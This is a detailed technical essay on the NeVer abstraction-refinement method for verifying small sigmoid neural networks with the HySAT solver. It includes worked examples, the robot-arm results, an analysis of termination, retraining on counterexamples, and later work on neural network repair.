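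Modern Boolean solvers use the same cycle of deciding, propagating and learning from conflicts. The usual SMT design separates the Boolean search from the arithmetic check, but Fränzle and colleagues merged them. In their solver, splitting an interval is a decision, like setting a Boolean variable to true, and learned constraints can include interval bounds. They report that this brings the large speed gains of Boolean solvers to non-linear arithmetic, and that their solver can handle several thousand arithmetic constraints over some thousands of variables.

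### Answers that are not solutions

Interval methods have trouble confirming that a solution exists. They can prove that none exists by emptying every interval, but a small box that remains nonempty may or may not contain a solution. HySAT cannot split intervals forever, so it stops once they are narrower than a set width. It may then return what its developers call a candidate solution. Scheibler and colleagues explain that each primitive constraint has a solution in such a box, but there may be no point that satisfies all of them.

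The equations y = x and y = x + 0.001 contradict each other. Suppose the solver stops splitting at a width of 0.01 and reaches the box where x and y both lie in [0.5, 0.51]. The box contains a solution to the first equation, x = y = 0.505, and one to the second, x = 0.5 and y = 0.501. Propagation could eventually expose the contradiction, but each step would trim only 0.001 from an interval. To avoid endless sequences of tiny steps, the solver discards any new bound that improves too little on the old one. If 0.001 counts as too little, the solver keeps the box and returns it as the answer.

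HySAT can also cause false alarms in NeVer, separately from the boxes around the sigmoid. It may return an interval for x even when the abstract network is safe, if the network's highest output is just under the upper bound. A smaller p often helps because it tends to lower that output, which widens the gap. Letting the solver split further would address the problem more directly. The 2010 paper distinguishes only satisfiable from unsatisfiable results and does not discuss candidate solutions.

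Scheibler and colleagues attribute these inconclusive answers to the undecidability of the full language that the solver accepts, which includes sines and exponentials. But NeVer's formula contains only linear constraints and Boolean connectives, for which exact decision procedures exist. The inconclusive answers therefore come from the choice of HySAT, and another kind of SMT solver could have given a definite answer about the abstract network.

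A candidate solution counts as a failure to prove safety, so it cannot produce a false proof. The iSAT algorithm always rounds the ends of its intervals outward, which protects "unsatisfiable" answers from rounding errors in the solver's own arithmetic. It does not protect them from rounding errors in the box heights, which NeVer calculates itself.

### Why use boxes at all?

HySAT accepts the exponential function, so NeVer could have given it the real sigmoid. The solver family has no division, but z = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) can be written as

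1 = z · (1 + exp(−y)),

and this is the direct encoding that Grundt and colleagues later gave to iSAT. Propagation then works in both directions on the curve itself. For the single-neuron example it would run backward from z ≥ 0.8 to y ≥ 1.386, apart from a little rounding, and leave no false strip.

The direct encoding also makes the solver's own splitting more useful, because with the real sigmoid every cut in x also tightens z, whereas with boxes narrowing x has no further effect on z once y is inside a box. Suppose the upper safety bound for the two-neuron network were 0.5 instead of 0.7. With boxes at p = 0.5, the abstract output can reach 0.625, so splitting could not prove the bound. With the real sigmoid, splitting the input range into 50 equal pieces would be enough, since even a plain interval evaluation stays below 0.494 on each piece.

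Pulina and Tacchella claim that theories with functions like the sigmoid are undecidable, citing the 2007 paper by Fränzle and colleagues, which also presents a solver for such functions. Undecidability therefore did not prevent them from trying the direct encoding, though it meant that the solver might not reach a conclusion. The 2010 paper does not report such a trial.

Their other argument, about how much computation exact reasoning takes, is more plausible. A formula with a few wide boxes is quick to check, and it may be enough to prove safety if the safety bounds are generous. NeVer adds precision only when a coarse model fails. Boxes also turn much of the arithmetic into a choice among alternatives, which suits a solver built for complicated Boolean structure, and they keep the formula linear, so solvers that don't support exponentials can handle it too.

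A direct encoding turns each sigmoid into a chain of primitive constraints. Scheibler and colleagues encoded both their network and the physics of the cart this way in iSAT3, and the solver performed poorly. One cause was the rule that discards small improvements, which left the intervals wider than necessary. Another was that the order of updates could force the solver to repeat work. If it updates h₁ = x + h₂ before h₂ = x², it has to update h₁ again afterwards, and their formulas contained hundreds of constraints like these. They replaced the chains with dedicated routines that calculate the bounds for a whole network or physics step at once.

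A coarse abstraction was also useful to Pulina and Tacchella because they wanted spurious counterexamples as training data, and boxes produce many of them. However, when Grundt and colleagues compared boxes with direct encodings in iSAT in 2022, the boxes were slower overall.

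## Spurious counterexamples and the refinement loop

When HySAT finds an input for which the abstract network's output leaves the safety bounds, NeVer runs the trained network on that input. If the trained network's output stays within the bounds, the counterexample is spurious, and NeVer makes the abstraction's boxes smaller and calls HySAT again.

### The algorithm

Pulina and Tacchella give the procedure in eleven lines of pseudo-code. The user supplies the training data, the number of hidden neurons, the number of training epochs, the safety bounds [l, h], a starting value for p, and a refinement rate r greater than 1.

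1. Train a network ν on the data. Of the versions produced in the successive epochs, keep the one with the smallest total error.
2. Build the abstract network for the current p.
3. Ask HySAT for permitted inputs whose abstract output can fall outside [l, h]. If there are none, stop and report that ν is safe.
4. Otherwise HySAT returns an interval for each input. Take the midpoint of each interval and compute ν at the resulting point s.
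5. If ν(s) lies outside [l, h], stop and report that ν is unsafe. If it lies inside, the counterexample is spurious, so divide p by r and go back to step 2.

The check in step 4 takes almost no computation. For the robot arm's network, it requires 21 multiplications, a few additions and three exponentials. Such a check is useful even when the solver works on an exact description of the network. Bunel and colleagues gave the commercial optimizer Gurobi a direct encoding of small networks that predict vehicle collisions, and some of the counterexamples it returned were wrong. They did not count a property as decided in those cases, even if it was in fact false.

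NeVer tests only the midpoint of the box of inputs that HySAT returns. If the network stays within the bounds at the midpoint but violates them elsewhere in the box, NeVer misses the violation and refines. The pseudo-code sets no limit on the number of rounds, so the loop runs until it reaches a verdict.

### A run by hand

The two-neuron network ν(x) = σ(2x) − σ(2x − 2), with x between −2 and 2, is small enough to follow through the whole loop. The safety bounds in this example are −0.6 and 0.6. The parameters are p = 0.5 and r = 1.1, the values used in the robot-arm experiments. The loop has to prove that the network is safe, which is true because the output never exceeds 0.462.

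| Round | p | Boxes per neuron | Highest abstract output | Inputs where it exceeds 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.625 | 0 to 0.027, and 0.973 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.4545 | 12 | 0.623 | 0.455 to 0.545, and 0.682 to 0.773 |
| 3 | 0.4132 | 14 | 0.574 | none |

Suppose that in the first round HySAT returns a narrow interval with midpoint x = 0.01. The first neuron's sum is then 0.02, which falls in the box from 0 to 0.5, whose top is at 0.625. The second neuron's sum is −1.98, just inside the left-hand tail, where the abstract sigmoid can be as low as 0. The abstract output can therefore reach 0.625 − 0 = 0.625. The real network gives 0.505 − 0.121 = 0.384, so the counterexample is spurious and NeVer divides p by 1.1.

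The new grid removes both of the strips that caused trouble in round 1 but creates two others. At x = 0.5, the sums are 1 and −1. The sum 1 falls in the box that starts at 0.909, whose top is 0.826, and −1 falls in the box that starts at −1.364, whose bottom is 0.204. The abstract output can now reach 0.623 at this input. It could reach only 0.587 in round 1, because −1 was a grid point and the bottom of the second neuron's box was exact. The real output is 0.462, so this counterexample is spurious too.

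The inputs that raise a false alarm cover 0.054 units of the range in round 1 and 0.182 units in round 2, so by this measure the second model is worse than the first. The highest abstract output hardly changes. Progress can be irregular in this way because the grids are not nested.

In round 3 the abstract output stays below 0.575 everywhere. It is at least −0.125 in all three rounds, so it always satisfies the lower bound. HySAT finds that the formula has no solution, and NeVer declares the network safe.

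A larger r would have reached a proof sooner. With r = 2, the second round has p = 0.25, so the error bound for this network, p/2, limits the abstract output to 0.462 + 0.125 = 0.587. But at p = 0.25 each neuron needs 24 boxes instead of 14. Raising r reduces the number of solver calls but risks giving the solver a much bigger formula than the proof requires.

### Triggered, not guided

The loop is a variant of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which Edmund Clarke and colleagues developed for model checking, the automatic exploration of every state a system can reach. *Detecting Spurious Counterexamples Efficiently in Abstract Model Checking* (2011) describes a version in which the abstract model leaves out variables that seem irrelevant to the property. If a checker finds a violation in this smaller model, a second program tests whether the original system can behave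 that way. If it cannot, a refinement tool adds detail to the model and the search starts again.

Suppose a lift's motor starts only when the door is locked. If the model omits the lock, the checker will find a run in which the lift moves with its door open. Replaying that run on the real design fails when the motor should start, which shows that the lock is the variable the model needs. The refined model includes the lock but still leaves out everything else, such as the display and the floor buttons.

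NeVer does not use its counterexamples in this way. Pulina and Tacchella write that refinement in their method is "not guided by the counterexample, but just caused by it", and call it counterexample-triggered abstraction refinement (CETAR). p shrinks by the same factor for every neuron and along the whole curve, whatever input HySAT returns.

In the hand-worked run, the first neuron's box is too high by 0.120 at x = 0.01 and the second neuron's is too low by 0.121, so a guided method could refine either. Suppose it splits the first neuron's box over [0, 0.5] in half. The top of the left half is at σ(0) + 0.25/4 = 0.5625, so the abstract output on that strip is at most 0.5625 and the false alarm disappears. HySAT's next call would find the false alarm in the other strip, near x = 1, and splitting the second neuron's box over [−0.5, 0] in half removes it. After these two refinements, a third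 call proves safety, with a highest abstract output of 0.587.

Both methods call the solver three times, but the guided method ends with 22 boxes over the two neurons and NeVer ends with 28. The difference hardly matters in a network this small, but it would grow with the number of neurons, because global refinement adds boxes for every neuron, including those that did not contribute to the false alarm.

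NeVer already has the information needed to guide refinement, because HySAT returns intervals for the hidden neurons' sums yⱼ and outputs zⱼ as well as for the inputs. A program could compare each zⱼ with the true σ(yⱼ) and refine the neuron for which |cⱼ| · |zⱼ − σ(yⱼ)| is largest. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) uses a similar rule for a different abstraction, which merges several neurons into one. Given a spurious counterexample, its algorithm finds the connection where merging has most changed the product of the weight and the value passing through it. It then separates the neuron at the end of that connection from its group.

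Guidance has drawbacks too. According to the 2019 paper, one split may not remove the counterexample, and several different splits may each remove it, so the choice is a heuristic. A local repair can also leave similar false alarms elsewhere, each requiring another call to the solver, whereas shrinking p everywhere may remove many at once. Pulina and Tacchella do not compare the two approaches. They say only that when a single number controls the precision, changing that number is sufficient. The Genoa group later returned to the idea in a 2022 workshop paper by Stefano Demarchi and Dario Guidotti on counterexample-guided refinement for neural networks, which appears in the list of publications on Neural Verification.

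### The robot-arm results

Pulina and Tacchella wanted the tightest symmetric bounds that NeVer could prove for the arm. HySAT returns only yes or no, so they had to guess the bounds and run NeVer on each guess. They started with the desired ±0.35 m, widened the interval after each violation, and narrowed it once they had a proof. The table lists the outcomes. Its p values follow from the loop count, since p is 0.5/1.1^(k−1) in the k-th loop.

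| Bounds (m) | Verdict | Loops | p in the last loop | Total time (s) | HySAT's share (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 8 | 0.257 | 1.95 | 1.01 |
| ±0.450 | unsafe | 9 | 0.233 | 3.15 | 2.10 |
| ±0.550 | unsafe | 12 | 0.175 | 6.87 | 5.66 |
| ±0.575 | safe | 11 | 0.193 | 6.16 | 4.99 |
| ±0.600 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| ±0.650 | safe | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

All six runs together took about 20 seconds on desktop computers with 2.13 GHz processors. In the two easiest cases, training the network took most of the time. The tightest safe interval is 64 percent wider than the desired one, and Pulina and Tacchella concede that it would not be very satisfactory in practice.

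The verdicts at ±0.55 and ±0.575 place the network's largest absolute output between 0.55 m and 0.575 m. This assumes that all six rows describe the same network, as the 2010 paper implies. NeVer trains a network at the start of every run, so the assumption holds only if training produced the same weights each time.

The two runs with bounds on either side of that extreme take the most work. On the safe side, this is because the bound is so close to the true extreme. At p = 0.5, the boxes overshoot the true output far enough to cross 0.575 m but not 0.6 m. Moving the bound inward by 25 millimetres therefore raises the number of loops from one to eleven and HySAT's time from 0.12 to 4.99 seconds. If the overshoot shrank in proportion to p, these loop counts would put the true extreme above roughly 0.557 m, but the hand-worked run showed that the overshoot can shrink unevenly.

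When the network can violate the bound, tightening the bound makes real violations more common and easier to find. If the bound is just below the network's extreme output, only a small region of inputs violates it. For inputs surrounding that region, only the abstract network violates the bound, and HySAT may return a point from either region. Smaller boxes shrink the surrounding region. At ±0.55, NeVer found eleven spurious counterexamples before a real one.

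The eight loops for ±0.35 are more surprising, because the network exceeds that bound by at least 0.2 m somewhere. NeVer needed much less computation to find a suitable input in the ±0.575 run, where the first counterexample was the set of joint angles for which the network outputs 0.484 m. This counterexample was spurious for ±0.575 but is a real violation of both ±0.35 and ±0.45. If the ±0.575 run had come first, a version of NeVer that stored outputs from earlier runs could have settled both cases without calling HySAT. HySAT could also have returned this input in the ±0.35 run, where it also satisfies the formula, but the different bound evidently led the search to other inputs.

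Near-ties also slow other verifiers. Bunel and colleagues compared several solvers on a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 ReLU neurons, varying the margin of the property. All the solvers took significantly longer when the margin was small, whether the property was true or false. Bunel and colleagues suggest that such properties are inherently hard, not just hard for a particular solver.

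### Is the method complete?

Pulina and Tacchella call their procedure "a complete abstraction-refinement algorithm to prove MLP safety". It is not complete in the logical sense, because it cannot prove every true bound. Perhaps they meant only that the pseudo-code covers the whole process from training to verdict. Elsewhere in the paper, they write more cautiously that they hope to reach a verdict within a reasonable number of refinements.

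For a safe network whose output stays at least m inside both bounds, the loop is guaranteed to end in a proof, because any p up to 4m/Σ|cⱼ| is small enough and NeVer reaches such a value after finitely many divisions by r. For the two-neuron network with bounds of ±0.6, m is 0.138 and Σ|cⱼ| is 2, so any p up to 0.276 is sufficient, and the loop reaches this range by round eight at the latest. It actually finished in round three, because the formula assumes the worst case, in which every box errs by its full height in the most harmful direction at the input where the output is highest.

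The guarantee also requires a solver that decides the formula exactly, which HySAT does not always do. Shrinking the boxes cannot make the gap between the abstract output and the bound wider than m. If m is smaller than HySAT can resolve, the solver may keep returning spurious counterexamples however small the boxes become.

With no margin between the network's outputs and the safety bounds, the loop can run forever even with a perfect solver. For example, the network ν(x) = σ(x), with x between −1 and 0 and safety bounds [0, 0.5], is safe because its highest output, σ(0) = 0.5, is within the bounds. But the box that starts at 0 extends up to 0.5 + p/4, so at x = 0 the abstract output can exceed 0.5 whatever p is. The real network passes the check every time, so NeVer keeps refining.

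A trained network will rarely touch its bound exactly, so the practical problem is small margins. When r is 1.1, each tenfold decrease in m adds 24 to the number of rounds that the guarantee may require. The rounds also take longer as the number of boxes grows, to the point where a single check of the arm at p = 0.005 took 27 hours.

Unsafe networks have no such guarantee, even when they break the bounds by a wide margin. If the upper bound for the two-neuron network is lowered to 0.45, just below its peak of 0.462, the real violations are the inputs from 0.316 to 0.684. At p = 0.5, the abstract output exceeds 0.45 for every input from −0.25 to 1.25. This range is four times as long, so a midpoint picked at random from it would be a real violation only about a quarter of the time.

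Refinement narrows this stretch but never removes it. Just to the left of 0.316, the true output is slightly below 0.45, and for every p the abstract output is above 0.45 at some of these inputs. A solver that always searched from the left and could isolate single points would return one of these spurious counterexamples in every round. HySAT would probably do better, because it returns boxes with some width and does not necessarily search in this order. In the arm experiments it always found a real violation in the end, but the algorithm does not guarantee this.

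This gap would have been easy to close. If NeVer also ran the concrete network on a growing number of random inputs in each round, it would almost certainly find any violation eventually, because the network is continuous and an input that breaks the bounds is surrounded by others that do. Bunel and colleagues' verifier similarly samples random points in each region it examines. NeVer could instead start at the midpoint and follow the network's slope towards the bound. In the two-neuron network, this leads from x = 0, where the output is 0.381, straight to the peak at x = 0.5. With either addition and an exact solver, the tie would be the only systematic failure left for a network with such a simple shape. With many inputs, following the slope can end at a lower peak, so sampling is safer.

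Ties are not a problem for CEGAR on a finite model, because if each refinement restores at least one missing variable, the abstract model eventually becomes the original and no counterexample is spurious. Splitting merged neurons also eventually restores the original network. But no positive value of p makes a set of boxes match the sigmoid exactly.

Bunel and colleagues left NeVer out of their comparison partly for this reason. They considered only piecewise linear networks, which excludes the sigmoid, but they also ruled out the 2010 paper by name as an over-approximation method that can "potentially lead to undecidable properties". A neuron that outputs max(0, y) has two linear pieces, so a network with N such neurons has at most 2^N combinations of pieces. A solver can check each combination exactly by linear programming, so the process must finish, although it may take far too long.

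Bunel and colleagues' objection is fair as far as it concerns NeVer's ability to reach a verdict. But "undecidable" is a confusing word, because a property that NeVer cannot decide may be easy to decide by other means, as the example with σ(x) and the bound 0.5 shows. They overstate their case when they also say that the approaches they exclude provide no formal guarantees. Apart from rounding errors in the box heights, a "safe" verdict from NeVer proves the property for every permitted input.

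An "unsafe" verdict is equally reliable, for the simpler reason that NeVer has evaluated the trained network at a permitted input and obtained an output outside the bounds, and anyone can repeat the calculation. While a run is still going, the user cannot tell from NeVer whether it will finish in the next round or run forever.

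## Retraining the network on counterexamples

Pulina and Tacchella also used spurious counterexamples to improve the network. A slightly less precise network might really break the bounds at such an input. They call the input a weak spot and suggest adding it to the training data and retraining the network. They call this process repair, a term they took from Gordon's earlier work on adaptive agents.

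For the robot arm, there is a simpler reason to expect retraining to help. The boxes can shift the output for any one input by only a limited amount, so spurious counterexamples tend to be inputs where the network's own output is already close to the bound. Every training example has a coordinate within ±0.35 m, so an output near 0.575 m is well outside the data and probably wrong.

### Adding the simulator's answer

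In the first experiment, manual repair, Pulina and Tacchella used the simulator to label new training points. They took the first spurious counterexample from the run with bounds of ±0.575 m, a set of joint angles for which the network outputs 0.484 m and the simulator gives 0.17 m. They added these angles to the 141 training examples with 0.17 m as the correct answer, trained a new network, and looked for the tightest bounds that NeVer could prove for it.

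They trained ten control networks, each on the original data plus one input drawn at random from the whole input box, again paired with its simulator value. They then ran a second round starting from the 142 examples, with a new counterexample and new random points.

| Training data | Tightest bounds proved (m) |
|---|---|
| 141 original examples | ±0.575 |
| Original examples and the first counterexample | ±0.4 |
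| Original examples and one random point (ten networks) | ±0.47 to ±0.6 |
| Original examples and both counterexamples | ±0.355 |
| Original examples, the first counterexample and one random point (ten networks) | ±0.4 to ±0.56 |

With two points added, the provable range was only 5 millimetres wider on each side than the desired ±0.35 m. In both rounds, the network with the counterexample did better than all ten controls. If counterexamples were no better than random points, the chance of this would be 1/11 in each round and 1/121 in both, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

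The controls also show how much the bounds change with any retraining. In the first round, adding a single random point improved them from ±0.575 to ±0.47 in the best case, so the ±0.4 result should be compared with ±0.47. In the second round, no control improved on the ±0.4 already proved, and at least one fell back to ±0.56, although it had gained only one more correct example. Pulina and Tacchella acknowledge that after retraining on a larger dataset, NeVer may be unable to prove bounds it could prove before.

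It is less clear that the verifier was needed. The first counterexample really does violate the desired bound of ±0.35, and a random point will rarely have an error that large. A more informative control would have been the input with the most extreme output among, say, 10,000 random ones, again labelled by the simulator. If retraining on that point had worked equally well, the benefit would come from correcting a large mistake, and the abstraction would be just one way of finding it.

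The experiment also covers only one task, one starting network and one counterexample per round. Pulina and Tacchella call the result "strong empirical evidence", but that is too strong for anything beyond this arm. They concede that they have no precise theoretical explanation for the result.

### Using the network's own answer

People usually train a network because they have no formula or simulator for the right answer. The automatic version of repair therefore labels each counterexample with the network's own output, which NeVer has already computed to check whether the counterexample is spurious. If the counterexample is spurious, NeVer divides p by 1.1 as before, adds the input and output to the training data, trains a new network, and builds the next abstraction from that network.

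If the counterexample is real, the loop still stops and reports that the network is unsafe. Automatic repair therefore uses only spurious counterexamples, even though a repair is most needed when the violation is real. It could not use a real counterexample in the same way, because the network's own output there is outside the bounds and would be a bad label.

Pulina and Tacchella again tried several bounds:

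| Bounds (m) | Verdict | Loops | Total time (s) | Training (s) | HySAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.350 | unsafe | 11 | 9.50 | 7.31 | 1.65 |
| ±0.400 | unsafe | 7 | 6.74 | 4.68 | 1.81 |
| ±0.425 | unsafe | 13 | 24.93 | 8.74 | 1.52 |
| ±0.450 | safe | 3 | 3.11 | 1.92 | 1.10 |

The provable range shrank from ±0.575 to ±0.45, still about 29 percent wider than desired. Training now takes most of the time in three of the four runs. NeVer trains once at the start and once after each spurious counterexample, so it trains once per loop, and each training takes about two thirds of a second.

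For ±0.425, training and HySAT together account for only 10.26 of the 24.93 seconds, whereas in the other rows they come within about half a second of the total. The printed HySAT time of 1.52 seconds may have a misplaced decimal point, since 15.2 seconds would make up nearly all of the missing time.

The successful run and manual repair each added two points. Two points labeled with the simulator's answers led to ±0.355, compared with ±0.45 for two labeled with the network's own answers. The comparison is rough because the points were different, but it suggests that correct labels matter a great deal.

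Pulina and Tacchella also ran the repair loop with p fixed at 0.5, so that only the network changed from one round to the next. NeVer proved the same ±0.45, but it needed 36 loops and 59.12 seconds. Because the boxes never became finer, the loop had to find a network that was provably safe even with the coarsest model. The 35 added points amounted to a quarter of the original data, and Pulina and Tacchella warn of a high risk of overfitting, where the network matches its training examples closely but predicts other inputs badly. They attribute the long running time mainly to retraining. At the usual speed, though, 36 trainings take about 24 seconds, so more than half of the time must have been spent on other steps.

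### Why would self-labelled points help?

A self-labelled point contains no new information about the arm. Suppose training has found the weights w₀ that minimise the total squared error E(w) on the original data. Adding the input s with the label ν(s) from that network changes the error to

E(w) + (ν_w(s) − ν_w₀(s))²,

where ν_w is the network with weights w. The new term is never negative, and it is zero at w₀. The old weights therefore still minimise the error, and perfect training could simply return the same network.

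Fitting a straight line shows the difference between the two kinds of label. The least-squares line through the points (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0.5) is y = 0.25x − 0.05, which gives 0.95 at x = 4. Adding the point (4, 0.95) leaves the line unchanged. If the true value at x = 4 is 0.5, adding (4, 0.5) instead lowers the line's value there to 0.58.

Pulina and Tacchella justify using the network's own labels by arguing that the trained network should accurately approximate the true function. That is reasonable for most inputs, but it is least likely to hold at weak spots. If the automatic procedure had started from the first counterexample of the ±0.575 run, it would have added an example with an error of 0.314 m to the training data.

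Any benefit must come from the imperfection of real training. A network retrained on different data gets different weights, and the six-dimensional input space has large regions with no examples to constrain its output. A spurious counterexample always has a label inside the safety bounds, so it pulls the new network towards a permitted value in one such region. This could keep the new network from becoming worse than the old one at that input, but it does not correct any of the old network's errors.

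The other possibility is that the loop benefits from repeated attempts. Retraining with one random point produced networks with bounds from ±0.47 to ±0.6. The loop trains one network after another until it proves one safe or finds a real violation, so it can have several chances to get a good one. The ±0.45 result is only slightly better than the best of the ten random controls. To separate the two explanations, one could retrain on the original data from new starting weights, or add random inputs with the network's own labels. Pulina and Tacchella ran no controls for the automatic version, so the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for manual repair.

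### The repaired network is a new network

When the repair loop ends with "safe", NeVer has proved the bounds for the last network it trained. The original network had a leave-one-out error of 0.024 m, but that figure may not hold for the new one, which has different weights. Making a network's output flatter can tighten its bounds but also worsen its predictions.

The 2010 paper reports no accuracy for any repaired network, which is its most serious omission on this subject. Repeating the leave-one-out test after adding two points would have meant training the network 143 times, which would have taken about a minute and a half. Pulina and Tacchella could also have used the simulator to measure the error at thousands of new inputs.

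*Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* points to a much simpler way to enforce the bounds, clamping the output. For the arm, any output above 0.35 m would become 0.35 m, and any output below −0.35 m would become −0.35 m. This guarantees the desired range immediately, which no repaired network achieved. At the first counterexample, however, a clamped network would output 0.35 m where the true value is 0.17 m, an error of 0.18 m. Repair is worth the effort only if it also makes the predictions more accurate, and without an accuracy measurement one cannot tell whether it did.

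### Counterexample training after NeVer

Alternating between a verifier that finds violations and a training step that removes them has since become common. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, cite the 2010 paper as an early example and ask whether such a loop must end. In the version they study, each training step has to find weights that satisfy the property at every counterexample so far. NeVer doesn't require this. Adding a point to its training data only changes the error that training tries to reduce, so the new network may still get that point wrong.

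Boetius and colleagues prove that the loop ends for linear models and for single sigmoid or ReLU neurons (a ReLU neuron outputs max(0, y)), provided the verifier always returns the worst violation. They leave the question open for neural networks with a bounded set of inputs, which is the usual case. They also show that the loop can run forever, even for a very simple model, if the verifier may return any violation.

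One example is the model θ − x with x between 0 and 1, whose output must not be negative. The repair step chooses the value of θ closest to zero that satisfies the property at all the counterexamples found so far. Starting from θ = 0, a verifier that looks for the worst violation returns x = 1, the repair step sets θ = 1, and the model is safe. Another verifier might return x = 1/6, then 1/4, then 3/10, and so on towards ½. Each is a real violation when it is found, and each repair raises θ just enough to remove it, so θ stays below ½ and never reaches the 1 needed for safety.

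HySAT returns the first solution it finds rather than searching for the worst violation. This may not matter much in practice. Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier on aircraft-control and digit-recognition networks. The verifier that searched for the worst violation usually needed fewer repair steps, but the one that returned the first violation it found was faster overall in most cases.

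Repair also removes the only termination guarantee for NeVer's loop, which applied to a fixed network whose outputs stayed within their bounds by some margin. Retraining changes that margin and the output weights in every round, so the value of p needed for a proof can change as p shrinks.

Engineers now use similar loops to find barrier functions, which certify that a controlled system never leaves a safe region. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) adds each violation to the training data, continues training from the previous weights, and repeats until the verifier accepts the result or a time limit expires. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) remarks that pairing an imprecise learner with a formal verifier "surprisingly works" on many different problems. Neither loop has to guess the correct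 output for a counterexample, because the training error penalises the amount by which the function violates a required inequality.

NeVer could have done the same with real violations. If the output at s is above h, a penalty of (ν(s) − h)² pushes it down and doesn't require the true position of the arm. But continuing from the previous weights would not have worked with self-labelled points, because the network has no error on them at those weights.

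Training on counterexamples does not necessarily produce a network that is easy to verify. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current verifier, lists this as a drawback, along with the need for specially designed starting weights. The tutorial recommends certified training, which includes the verifier's own bounds in the training error. This method divides the input domain into boxes and calculates, for each box, a lower bound g on a quantity that must be positive. For an upper safety bound, this quantity would be h − ν(x). Training then reduces the average of max(0, −g) over the boxes. Gradient descent can do this because g is a differentiable function of the weights. On a model of a drone moving in two dimensions, the network from certified training was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

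Certified training responds to a spurious counterexample more directly than NeVer does. A false alarm indicates that the proved bound is too loose, and certified training includes the bound in the objective, whereas NeVer adds a single training point in the hope that the next network will be easier to prove. A crude form of certified training would have been possible even with NeVer's boxes. At any single input, the abstract output interval is (p/4)Σ|cⱼ| wide, so penalizing large output weights would have narrowed it everywhere. Certified training does not guarantee success either, and the finished network still needs a proof.

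### Repairs with guarantees

Some recent methods prove properties of the repair itself. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) work on classifiers that treat two people differently when they differ only in a sensitive attribute such as age or gender. They object that retraining on sampled pairs leaves other similar inputs unchecked, and that gradient steps may not fix the sampled pairs. Both objections apply to the points NeVer adds for retraining.

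Their method first uses interval bounds to bring the network's internal values closer together over the set of inputs similar to a given one. It then holds the earlier layers fixed and uses an optimisation solver to choose new weights for the last layer, with fairness over that whole set as a hard constraint. If the solver finds weights, the network is provably fair on every set in the repair data. Measured over the full input space, fairness also improved by 93 percent on average, against 73 percent for the best competing method, but the method doesn't guarantee fairness there. NeVer's final proof applies to the entire input box, so its guarantee covers more.

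The last-layer step would have suited NeVer's networks well. With the hidden neurons fixed, the output ν(s) is linear in the output weights cⱼ and the constant d. Requiring ν(s) to lie within [l, h] at each input in a list then gives a set of linear inequalities, and a standard solver can either find values of cⱼ and d that satisfy them exactly or show that none exist.

A repair should also preserve behaviour that was already right. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) treats networks with the same one-hidden-layer structure as NeVer's, but with ReLU neurons. After an edit to the weights, a solver has to prove that the unwanted output no longer occurs anywhere in one box of inputs, and that the outputs worth keeping still have the right sign throughout other boxes. Each proof shows that the negated claim has no solution, as in NeVer. NeVer had no equivalent of the second kind of proof, although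 Zakrzewski's earlier method for bounding the difference between a network and a look-up table could have served a similar purpose.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) handles a newly discovered unsafe region in a single step, without repeated counterexamples, by building a new safety certificate for a box around the region. Like Zakrzewski's method, it checks conditions at grid points and adds margins for the gaps between them, but its grid has to cover only the box under repair.

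Controllers with a finite number of possible settings allow stronger results. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) divide the possible states of a system into finitely many cells, with one fixed action per cell. If the verifier cannot rule out an accident, their method searches for safer actions at that step or earlier ones and changes only the relevant cells. They prove that the method always ends, either with a controller that is certified safe or with the answer "unknown".

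They also compared their method with retraining on failures, in a task where a car must not hit the one in front. Both retraining methods combined corrected actions for the failing states with 100,000 safe examples labelled by the old controller. Using the old controller's labels makes sense because the safe examples are meant to preserve its behaviour, while the other examples supply the correction.

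| Method | Outputs changed | Average change, on a scale from −1 to 1 | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing individual cells | 8% | 0.036 | 2 |
| Retraining the same kind of controller | 97% | 0.324 | 25 |
| Retraining a ReLU network | 48% | 0.036 | 1,760 |

All three methods ended with a certified controller. The percentages count even tiny changes, and for the ReLU network the average change was no larger than with the cell-by-cell method. But for controllers of the same kind, retraining altered the behaviour about nine times as much. Kresse and colleagues also tested the controllers in simulated drives after repairing individual cells. The share of drives ending in a collision fell from 12–33 percent to zero, and the average driving-quality score rose by more than half.

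Their proof of termination relies on the number of controllers being finite, which follows from having finitely many cells and actions. Each failure adds a constraint that rules out the current controller, so the search eventually runs out of candidates. The argument does not apply to NeVer's network, because its 25 real-valued parameters have infinitely many possible settings.

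## Why the method stayed with tiny networks

NeVer starts with coarse boxes because fine ones require a great deal of computation. Pulina and Tacchella measured how much on one of their easiest robot-arm problems, proving that the three-neuron network stays within ±0.65 m. Boxes of width 0.5 are enough for this proof. They repeated it with boxes ten and a hundred times narrower to see whether NeVer could skip the refinement loop by starting with a precise model.

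| p | Boxes per neuron | Combinations of boxes | Variables | Clauses | HySAT's time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 1,000 | 599 | 2,501 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 178 | 5.6 million | 5,273 | 29,322 | 30.26 |
| 0.005 | 2,676 | 19 billion | 50,774 | 443,400 | 96,116 |

The variables and clauses describe HySAT's internal formula, where a clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. NeVer reported "safe" every time, so the extra precision did not change the result. At p = 0.05, this single check took HySAT more than twice as long as all six runs without repair, which took 14 seconds in total. At p = 0.005, it took almost 27 hours.

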